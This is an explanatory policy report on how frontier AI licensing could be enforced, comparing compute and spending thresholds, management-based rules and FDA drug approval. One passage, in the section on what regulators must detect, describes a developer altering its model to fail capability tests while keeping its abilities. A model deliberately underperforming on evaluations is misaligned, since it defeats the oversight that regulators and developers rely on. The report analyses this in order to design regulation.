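# Enforcing AI licensing through institutions rather than technical measurement

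## What an AI licence is, and the dispute over enforcing it

A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. A government grants it on conditions and can withdraw it. American companies need one to run a commercial nuclear reactor or to sell a vaccine, and banks in the European Union need one to operate. Since 2023, researchers, senators and some AI companies have proposed a licence for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They argue that such a model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or might carry out very damaging cyberattacks, and that a fine after the event would come too late.

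People disagree about whether such a licence could be enforced. One camp holds that governments cannot restrict AI development until they can detect and measure it by technical means, such as instruments, tests and computer logs. The other camp thinks AI licensing could work in much the same way as drug and financial regulation, where regulators rely heavily on mandatory company records, auditors, whistleblowers and the threat of prosecution.

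### Licensing and its neighbours

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main American proposals for AI rules into four regimes. Disclosure requires developers to give information to the public. Registration requires them to give information to the government, usually with a ban on operating unregistered models. Under licensing, officials must review and approve a developer's application before the activity starts. In auditing, a company's own staff, a customer or an outsider checks the company or one of its systems against stated requirements.

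In practice, a regime is a licence if an official can refuse approval. A law's label is a poor guide to this. American pesticide "registration" is a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it. A government that insists on reviewing audits before a model's release has in effect created a licence too.

Guha and colleagues assess each regime's technical and institutional feasibility. Technical feasibility depends on whether agreed engineering solutions exist for what the rule demands. A rule that all AI-written text must carry a hidden watermark does badly on this test, since experts dispute whether anyone can watermark text reliably. Institutional feasibility depends on whether the executive branch has the people, expertise and authority to write the rule and carry it out.

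Institutions can fail to enforce a rule even when breaches are technically easy to detect. Sponsors of clinical trials, for example, must post their results to a federal database, and noticing an overdue report takes no special science. Yet a study that Guha and colleagues cite found almost 55 per cent of a sample of trials in breach. Penalties for delay can reach thousands of dollars, but officials had avoided punishing anyone.

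Guha, Lawrence and colleagues have both technical and institutional doubts about AI licensing. A crash test imitates real car accidents, but a general-purpose model has no fixed job, so it is hard to say what a test should imitate. Developers also update their models often, and somebody has to decide when an update is large enough to need a new licence. On the institutional side, their earlier policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), reported that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States were going into government.

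### What the licence would cover

Proposals differ over which activity needs permission. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides AI development into three stages that could each require a licence, using Microsoft and OpenAI as examples. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre that houses the chips. OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it to customers. A single licence could also cover all three stages, or a release licence could include conditions on how the model was trained.

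A different approach is to license the company. In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing dominant technology platforms, which their bill identified by number of users and sales. The bill would have required executives to certify each year that their company was complying with the law.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license advanced AI, as Guha and colleagues recount. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group of 24 from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, made the fullest early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They suggested a licence for releasing a frontier model widely, similar to drug approval, and possibly a second for developing one. The second might be needed, they argued, because a thief can steal a model before its release, and a company may use a model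 internally or test it on a small scale without ever releasing it widely. They also thought that licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). It would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, data governance, testing before release and reporting harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. Only the testing requirement directly concerns what a model can do, while the others concern how the company runs itself. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's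 *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but AGORA lists the framework as proposed and not enacted.

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a frontier AI licence in force as of late 2026. Some narrower AI is licensed. By August 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, each for a defined medical purpose. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centred on transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reports.

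In July 2026 the White House was reportedly close to finalising a framework for evaluating advanced models before their release. The scheme was officially voluntary, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about how voluntary it would prove. A draft Senate bill would go further and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has since called for a power to block risky training. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" and independent verification of companies' safety claims among the gaps in the country's arrangements.

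### Drawing the line with training compute

Any such licence needs a boundary between the models it covers and the rest. A common starting point is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform in training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (A similar abbreviation, FLOPS, often means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip and not the size of a training run.) A rough total comes from multiplying four quantities:

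training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Fennimore, runs 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Fennimore would need a licence under a hypothetical law that required one for runs above 10^25 FLOP.

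A regulator can apply a training-compute threshold before training starts, when there is no model to test, and can often work out the compute from chip invoices or cloud-computing bills. Compute measures the size of the training effort, which is only a proxy for danger. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it as an initial way to identify frontier models and expected to refine it, because better data and algorithms also produce better models. Further training, new prompting techniques and added software tools can raise a model's abilities after the compute has been counted.

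Developers can also avoid the threshold by training several models below it and combining their outputs, as the 2023 brief by Guha and colleagues describes. Fennimore could divide its computing among four models at just under 8 × 10^24 FLOP each without applying for a licence, though the four together might not match the single large model.

### The argument about enforcement

Part of the background to the dispute is a warning to researchers trying to build fair algorithms. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that fairness belongs to institutions such as courts and employers, and that researchers make a category error when they treat it as a property of software. One of their examples is a program that scores defendants for a judge deciding on bail. Its designers may guarantee that the scores, used as directed, keep racial disparities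 below some limit, but the guarantee may no longer hold if the judge follows the scores only some of the time.

They named five such traps. The relevant one here is the solutionism trap, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) restates as failing to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) extended the idea to AI safety research but put it more mildly, describing the mistake as believing that technical solutions *alone* can settle social and political problems. The difference matters for licensing because someone who accepts the milder version can still hold that a technical tool is a necessary part of the answer.

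Restricting AI by law seems to require no engineering breakthrough. If engineers cannot yet make a powerful model reliably safe, a legislature can require permission to build it, or forbid it outright, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act introduced in Congress in September 2026 would do.

Critics answer that applying the law raises the technical problem again. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, takes the example of a pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI. He asks whether the pause would cover a programmer using an AI coding assistant to tidy up the training software, or an assistant that runs the experiments and picks the best results. He is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear, enforceable definition.

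The other worry is evasion. Guha and colleagues call AI licensing particularly susceptible to it, above all outside the United States, and compare licensing to export controls. Governments found software exports hard to track, so they turned to controlling hardware. The chipmaker Nvidia then designed a slower chip that fell below the American limit. Proposals for direct monitoring of AI chips respond to the same difficulty. These critics think a restriction that nobody can check binds only the companies that choose to obey it.

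Defenders of licensing reply that in other industries institutions do most of the checking. Anderljung and colleagues point to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a company typically must get permission first, report regularly afterwards and follow safety rules throughout. They list the ways a regulator could learn what an AI company is doing: compulsory reports, audits, protection for whistleblowers, and powers to demand information and visit sites. They also cite the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which uses administrative tools. Most people who hold these materials must register, comply with handling rules, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections.

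The comparison supports the defenders only up to a point. Neither Anderljung and colleagues nor Smith, who also favours licensing, proposed that paperwork should replace measurement. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that all administrative enforcement depends on adequate information, and that the field lacked a robust set of tests for dangerous abilities. Smith judged in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was "very much in its infancy".

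The critics' case has a weakness too, because better measurement tools would not fix a problem they cite. The 2023 brief by Guha and colleagues warned that some AI rules might turn out "hollow", and its example was an audit with malleable standards, done by an auditor paid by the company being audited.

### Three things a regulator might have to detect

"Enforcement" covers several jobs, and people on either side of the argument can have different ones in mind. Fennimore can show what they are.

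Suppose first that Fennimore never applies for a licence. It rents chips from several cloud companies under different names and trains its model of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is unlicensed development. The regulator has no file on Fennimore, has received no reports from it and has sent no auditor, because it doesn't know about the training run. Somebody has to discover the run by technical or non-technical means, whether from electricity use, chip sales, the cloud companies' customer records or an employee who talks.

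Now suppose that Fennimore does hold a licence. Before release, it must test whether its model helps with biological weapons. It must also protect the weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, from thieves who could copy them. The launch is running late, so the managers skip the test and sign a form saying that they ran it. In this case the regulator has to detect company conduct. People inside Fennimore know the truth, the test results are missing, and there are probably messages about the decision. The regulator needs to get facts that somebody already has, and auditors, investigators and whistleblowers do this sort of work in other industries.

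Suppose finally that Fennimore obeys every condition and runs the test honestly, and the model passes. Six months later a customer finds that, with a cleverer prompt and some extra software, the model gives exactly the help that the test should have ruled out. The difficulty here is with the model's properties, meaning what it can do and tends to do. No one lied and no record is false. A subpoena or a whistleblower could not have revealed the problem earlier, because nobody at the company knew about it. Smith notes that even leading developers discover new abilities and safety problems after training and release.

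The categories can overlap. Guha and colleagues describe a developer that tries to stay outside the rules by subtly altering its model to fail the qualifying tests while keeping its abilities. A regulator who looked only at the scores would be fooled, but the engineers who altered the model would know.

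## Regulating the company instead of the model

A model's dangerous abilities can surprise even the engineers who built it, so a law that depends on measuring those abilities is hard to apply. Some scholars would therefore regulate the company instead. Management-based regulation requires a company to plan for its own risks, follow the plan and keep proof that it did. Entity-based regulation determines which companies a law covers by their size or spending, regardless of the characteristics of their individual models. A law can use either approach without the other.

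### Means, results or management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the general theory, in which a regulator can intervene when a company plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches the public. A rule about actions prescribes means, such as a particular pollution filter. A rule about output sets a measured result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the company find the cheapest way to meet it. A rule about planning, or management-based rule, requires the company to identify its hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct what goes wrong.

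Meat inspection shows why regulators turned to regulating how companies manage their processes. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method known as "poke and sniff", which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant charts its process, lists what could go wrong at each stage and identifies the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, checks it at stated intervals, records the readings and specifies what staff will do after a breach.

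Coglianese and Lazer think prescribing results works well when the government can easily measure them. Prescribing means works well when companies are similar and their technology is stable, because one instruction then suits them all. The case for prescribing management is strongest when results are hard to measure and companies differ.

Frontier AI meets the condition about measurement. The harm that most worries legislators is a rare catastrophe. Chemical plants posed the same difficulty, because nobody had a simple test for safe handling and a serious accident was already unlikely in any given year. Frontier AI meets the condition about differences less well, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while the federal rule on chemical accidents that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 workplaces. But the AI companies change their methods quickly, and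 Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as a form of difference.

### What the regulator still has to judge

A company that writes its own plan may prefer not to learn too much. Coglianese and Lazer show this with a small calculation. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that a safety review will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, and otherwise expects nothing. The review has an expected value of $100,000, so the company will carry it out unprompted if it costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that the review uncovers a problem whose repair would cost the company $2 million and benefit only the public, and suppose the regulator would force the repair:

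expected value = (0.1 × $1 million) − (0.1 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The company now does better by skipping the review. If the review itself costs $50,000, the expected penalty for skipping it must exceed $150,000 before the company has a reason to conduct it. An AI developer faces a similar calculation when it decides whether to run a test that might delay a launch.

They consider the most common case to be one in which companies have too little reason to plan properly or to carry out a costly plan, so the regulator has to enforce both. The regulator then needs access to the company's data, enough expertise to tell whether the plan fits the data, and a way to see whether staff follow the plan. The main reason for letting the company write the plan is that it knows its own process best, but that knowledge also helps it leave out hazards that an inspector would never notice.

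The early record in food safety was mixed. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check whether a plant followed its plan and lacked the training to judge the plan itself. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had an incomplete hazard analysis. Even so, Salmonella in meat fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. This before-and-after comparison does not control for other causes, so the new system may account for only part of the decline.

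The department also kept testing meat for Salmonella and E. coli. The plans supplemented direct measurement, and without the tests nobody would have known whether contamination had fallen.

### Management rules for AI

Coglianese has since applied the theory to AI with a computer scientist, Colton Crum. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode where postcodes correlate with race.

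Under this proposal, companies would document what a system is for, identify how it might fail or cause harm, and repeatedly plan, act, check and correct. The law could also require adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and could open the company's records to regulators and outside auditors. One example in the proposal is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her consistently. The proposal suggests that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is a guess made in hindsight, but it shows how reviewing a plan could improve a product the reviewer has never tested.

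Coglianese and Crum would impose stricter duties where the potential harm is greater or the past record is worse. These duties could include getting a regulator's approval for the management plan. If the company may not proceed without that approval, the rule amounts to a licence. Coglianese and Lazer report that Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, while the American agency, which had less money, checked them afterwards. Advance approval would be more practical for a handful of AI companies than for thousands of fish processors, although each AI company's plan would be much harder to assess.

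Coglianese and Crum accept that some companies will only go through the motions, and conclude that the system needs some kind of audit. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) observes that nearly all Western regulation of AI so far, voluntary or mandatory, is management-based. There is more disagreement about which companies to cover. Coglianese and Crum suggest starting with two questions: whether a human doing the same task would warrant regulation, and what is the worst that could happen. These are sensible questions for a legislature, but a company cannot use them to work out whether it needs a licence.

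### The trouble with counting operations

Many legislators have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That month, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use o1-mini as an example of a capable model that a training-compute threshold would miss. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. Models of this kind do better when they use more compute while answering, which a training-compute threshold does not count. A developer can also set dozens of small models to work on parts of one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan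 see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than a single large model.

The example shows that a capable model can fall below the licensing threshold, though skill at coding does not by itself make a model dangerous. The model came from OpenAI, one of the largest developers, so a rule aimed at large companies would have covered it. The example therefore supports regulating companies only when the capable small models come from large companies.

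A fixed threshold may also come to cover too many models. Only a handful exceed 10^26 FLOP in 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator could keep raising the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect compute to become a steadily worse guide to what a model can do.

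They also argue that training compute is becoming hard to define. Developers once spent about 99 per cent of it on the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, observers estimated that the later stages used 10 to 20 per cent. A developer that used 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the initial stage and 1.2 × 10^25 on later training would have a total of 9.7 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If it used another 10^25 FLOP to have an older model write training examples, and the law counted that too, the total would be 1.07 × 10^26 and the law would cover the developer.

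A training threshold raises many questions about what counts towards it. When a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? Does an experimental technique count if it did not improve the model? If a model keeps learning after release, is all its use training? A model above the threshold might also discover a more efficient design, and the developer could use it to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a legislature could answer all of these questions, but each has several reasonable answers, states may choose different ones, and companies will favour whichever keeps them under the threshold.

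The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) is more favourable to compute thresholds, because developers can usually tell with confidence whether a model exceeds them. That seems right for developers well above or below a threshold, and disputes over how to count compute would matter mostly to those close to it.

A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise caution about this for now, because experts disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models.

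### Risks that lie outside the model

Some of the risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan come from a company's conduct rather than any model's properties. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such problems. A rule about how the company handles its models would not cover these failures.

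Other risks come from combining models. One model might be a very capable agent with no knowledge of non-public research on biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. So American law regulates many financial companies as companies, but regulates drugs as individual products. A widely used AI system is like the financial product because its safety depends on continuing work, such as watching for new ways to get around its safeguards.

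### Spending as the trigger

One sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The research must be aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of a typical human. The $1 billion figure is an example, and a legislature could change it, count only spending on computing, or combine it with a compute threshold.

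A regulator would apply this test by reading a company's accounts and budgets. Once a company was covered, its duties could extend to its security, its staff and all its models, including small ones like o1-mini. The regulator would also have less need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, a problem Guha and colleagues raised about licensing. A covered company could report regularly on any major new abilities it had found in its models, and report big decisions in between.

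It can also be unclear which spending counts. A company that runs both a search engine and a chatbot would have to decide how much of the cost of a shared data centre counts as covered research. Accountants routinely divide shared costs, but a company near the $1 billion threshold would have the same reason to choose a favourable method as a developer near the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

### What current laws use

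The European Union's AI Act bases extra duties on the model. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which bring those duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of users.

California, New York and Illinois combine a model threshold with a company threshold. California's SB 53, in the text reproduced by AGORA, covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which settles one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions. The definition does not mention computing used to generate training data. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than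 $500 million in revenue the year before. An earlier version set that figure at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, came closer to a spending trigger. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. An amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law doesn't cover companies that only use or host other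 developers' models. The Illinois law uses the same two thresholds, and both it and the amended New York law take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

These state laws therefore stop short of what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. A company that spends billions on AI research but never starts a training run above 10^26 FLOP is not covered at all. A company that starts such a run but relies on investors' money and has little revenue is exempt from the heavier duties.

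### Three developers

Three invented companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. Castellan, a large laboratory, spends $6 billion a year on AI research, has $3 billion in revenue and has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Wrenfield, a newcomer, spends $80 million a year and has $20 million in revenue. It trained its model with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model computes for a long time before answering and gives as much help with biological weapons as Castellan's. Ostrander, a telephone company with $40 billion in revenue, spends $1.5 billion a year trying to build general-purpose models, but its largest took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and performs poorly.

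| Trigger | Castellan | Wrenfield | Ostrander | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Missed | Operations used in training |
| Training above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Covered | Operations used in training |
| Training above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Missed | Operations and revenue |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Covered | Missed | Covered | Spending on covered research |
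| Dangerous abilities | Covered | Covered | Missed | What the model can do |

Every trigger covers Castellan, so the choice matters mainly for the other two. The spending trigger covers Ostrander, whose weak models pose little danger, but misses Wrenfield, whose model is dangerous. Only the trigger that requires testing the model classifies both correctly. The European Commission could designate Wrenfield's model, but it would first need some evidence of what the model can do. An early version of SB 1047 might also have covered Wrenfield, because it included models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Legislators later dropped that clause and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

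### Testing the case for company-level rules

Castellan might try to avoid the spending trigger by splitting into seven companies that each spend about $860 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this tactic before. Banking regulators use common-control tests, which treat companies under the same control as one, and labour law has a similar test for linked employers. They add that a sham division would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together, and it defines an affiliate by direct or indirect control. A regulator can apply such a test using ownership records, without technical detection. Common control would be harder to show if Castellan paid an independent laboratory to do some of its research.

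Wrenfield is a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that "we do not have any very good answer" to how the law should deal with them. If only a few such companies existed, a second set of company-level rules might work. If there were many, governments might consider strict limits on who can possess or use powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan fear for personal liberty and doubt that the limits would work without close international cooperation. They also favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. In SB 53, California's legislature likewise acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. Company-level rules will miss more of these developers if capable models become cheaper to train.

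Even for Castellan, the trigger establishes only that the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan call their proposal a framework and leave open what a covered company would have to do. The requirements could range from publishing information to accepting constant inspection, as nuclear plants do. Castellan's accounts can show that it needs a licence, and its records can show whether it guards its secrets and follows its plan, but an official deciding whether to let it release a model would still need evidence about the model.

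## How drug licensing works and what it has to measure

An official deciding whether a company may release an AI model needs evidence about the model. Drug law makes the company seeking approval produce the evidence, which is much of its appeal to people who want to license AI. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said that future models should be released only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for the same kind of approval system in October, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

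The executive order President Trump signed in June did much less. Developers can choose whether to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, stressed that the order expressly forbids new licensing (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

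### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company called Pellworth has found a compound that may lower blood pressure. Its scientists give the compound to animals, measure the effects on their organs and write up the results. Pellworth then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people, since every drug under study in the United States needs Investigational New Drug status. Much of the written request consists of laboratory results, which Pellworth has paid for.

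*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the trials that follow. In Phase I, doctors give the drug to healthy volunteers and look for basic toxicity. In Phases II and III, they give it to people with the disease to learn whether it works and is safe for them. Nurses take readings, laboratories check blood samples for signs of liver damage, and staff enter the results in each patient's file. Pellworth pays for all this too. Carpenter and Ezell think these experiments, rather than the FDA's review, account for most of the cost of approval regulation.

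Pellworth and the FDA agree on what will count as success by choosing an end point, a measured outcome suited to the disease (AI Now Institute, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, 2024). Pellworth would probably use blood pressure. This is a surrogate end point, because it stands in for the strokes that patients want to avoid. Blood pressure can be measured in a minute, while strokes take years to show up in the data.

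Next, Pellworth puts its trial results and manufacturing data into one very large application. The FDA's reviewers analyse the company's data themselves but don't repeat the trials, and the AI Now Institute notes that they sometimes reach a different conclusion. Fees from drug companies help pay for the review. This worries the institute because the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies it is judging.

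The FDA may also inspect the factory. Inspectors read procedures and production records, look at the equipment and ask for proof that the factory's own tests work. The tests follow methods published by the United States Pharmacopeia, a non-governmental body that also sets standards for a drug's purity and strength. A product that fails to meet them is legally adulterated. The FDA pays for the inspection, and Pellworth pays to test its product.

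Officials then weigh the drug's benefits against its risks and approve or refuse it. If they approve it, Pellworth must send the FDA any reports of side effects it receives. Doctors and patients can also report side effects, but no law requires them to. The FDA also searches electronic health records for signs of harm. It can require further trials at Pellworth's expense, change the label or take the drug off the market.

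A little arithmetic shows why the checks continue after approval. If a side effect strikes a proportion p of patients, and n patients take part in the trials, then

chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In a trial of 3,000 patients, Pellworth has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in one person in 1,000, but only about a 6 per cent chance of seeing one that occurs in one person in 50,000. If a million people later take the pill, about 20 of them will have the rarer side effect.

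### The burden of proof

Carpenter and Ezell call this arrangement approval regulation. A regulator requires a company to test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The FDA therefore doesn't have to discover that Pellworth's pill is dangerous to keep it off the market. The pill stays off if Pellworth runs no trials, or runs trials too small to show anything.

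Unlike drug licensing, American enforcement against AI companies mostly begins after a product is released. The AI Now Institute says a case often starts with a news story, a researcher's audit or a whistleblower, and an agency then has to investigate whether the company broke the law. No federal law requires a risk evaluation before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill of December 2026 that would require independent testing first.

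A government can have the power to block a model without putting the burden of proof on the developer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a draft bill by the AI company Anthropic would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If officials had to establish that threat, a model would be released when evidence was lacking, whereas under drug law a lack of evidence leads to refusal.

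The burden of proof also affects whether a company wants to look for safety problems. Coglianese and Lazer's imaginary company skipped its safety review because the review might have uncovered a problem that was expensive to fix. If it could sell nothing without the review, and expected sales to bring in $5 million, it would do the review despite that risk. But it would then have a reason to make the results look good. Some companies have invented results, as the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy did. The FDA therefore also needs inspectors and the threat of prosecution, which can extend to executives.

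Pellworth will also want to stay on good terms with the FDA. Patents make the newest drugs the most profitable, so even a rich company needs the agency to approve its next one. Leading AI developers release models often, so a licensing agency could have similar influence over them.

The FDA has less leverage over a company once its drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted 8 more for review, leaving 51 outstanding. Some of those studies may have needed longer than five years. Still, an AI regulator should be wary of approving a model based on tests that the developer promises to run later.

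### Doctors and insurers

Pellworth would struggle to make money if it ignored the FDA. Most patients get prescription drugs through a doctor and expect an insurer to pay, and insurers generally cover only the drugs on their lists. Carpenter and Ezell say this makes the insurance market a regulator in practice, though an imperfect one, since people still buy unproven supplements and grow their own cannabis.

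Doctors and insurers can also turn down a drug the FDA has approved. The AI Now Institute calls them a second line of defence when the FDA's review was not rigorous enough. It finds nothing as well developed in AI, where few professionals have a duty to the people a system affects.

A customer can start using a new AI model within minutes, without approval from a professional or an insurer. Legislators could create a similar barrier, for instance by forbidding cloud companies to host unlicensed models. But no barrier between seller and customer would stop an AI developer from profiting from a model by using it for its own research. A drug company has no such option, because it earns nothing from a pill that nobody takes.

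### The heparin contamination

Heparin is a blood thinner that hospitals give to patients during surgery and kidney dialysis. Most of the American supply comes from pig intestines. In China, small workshops extract the raw material, and traders known as consolidators combine it and sell it to refineries. In 2004 Baxter, one of the two main American suppliers, asked the FDA for permission to get heparin's active ingredient from Changzhou SPL, a new factory in China.

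The FDA approved the change without visiting the factory, Changzhou SPL. An employee had picked a different company, "Changzhou Pharmaceutical", from a computer menu, according to the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008), prepared for a US House hearing. Inspectors had visited that company's factory in 2002, so the agency saw no need for another inspection. The Chinese authorities classed Changzhou SPL as a chemical plant, and their drug regulator probably never oversaw it, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin*. Baxter relied on another company's earlier assessment and did not do its own audit of the factory until 2007.

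By May 2006 someone in the supply chain had begun mixing oversulfated chondroitin sulfate into heparin. One FDA official put the cost of the substitute at about $20 a kilogram, against $2,000 for crude heparin. Like heparin, the substitute thins the blood, and the standard tests could not distinguish the two.

The first sign of trouble was a series of severe allergic reactions in patients, which dialysis clinics reported in January 2008. Federal health researchers compared 21 clinics that had seen such reactions with 23 that had not, and found a strong association with Baxter's heparin. Baxter began recalling it that month, but nobody yet knew what was wrong with it. *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how the FDA brought in outside chemists. On 6 March, about two months after the first report, the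 FDA published tests that could detect contaminated heparin. It named the contaminant 11 days later.

Since October 2009, the American standard for heparin has required two techniques that can detect the substitute. Nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy records how a sample's atomic nuclei behave in a strong magnetic field, which depends on the structure of the molecules around them. Chromatography separates a mixture into its components. The FDA learned that the contamination dated from 2006 after companies tested samples they had kept.

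The House staff thought that an inspection in 2004 could not have detected a counterfeit ingredient that reached patients years later. But it might have revealed how poorly the factory was run. When FDA inspectors finally went there in February 2008, they found that the factory could not show that its process removed impurities and had no adequate way of vetting its suppliers. Baxter's auditors had visited five months earlier and judged it far more favourably.

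Two Chinese consolidators also refused inspectors full access, and one would not let them see its laboratory or records. The FDA classified both visits as "no action indicated". The agency was already stretched and had inspected only 8 per cent of foreign drug factories in the 2007 financial year (GAO, 2011). Inspecting every foreign factory every two years would have cost more than $67 million (PBS News Hour, 2008), far more than the FDA had budgeted.

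The House staff attributed at least 81 deaths to the contaminated heparin. The FDA could not confirm a figure, partly because the paperwork was poor. Only 13 of the 94 death reports it analysed gave the patient's batch number. No one established who had added the substitute. Chinese officials denied that the contamination had happened in China and declined a request that would have allowed a joint criminal investigation.

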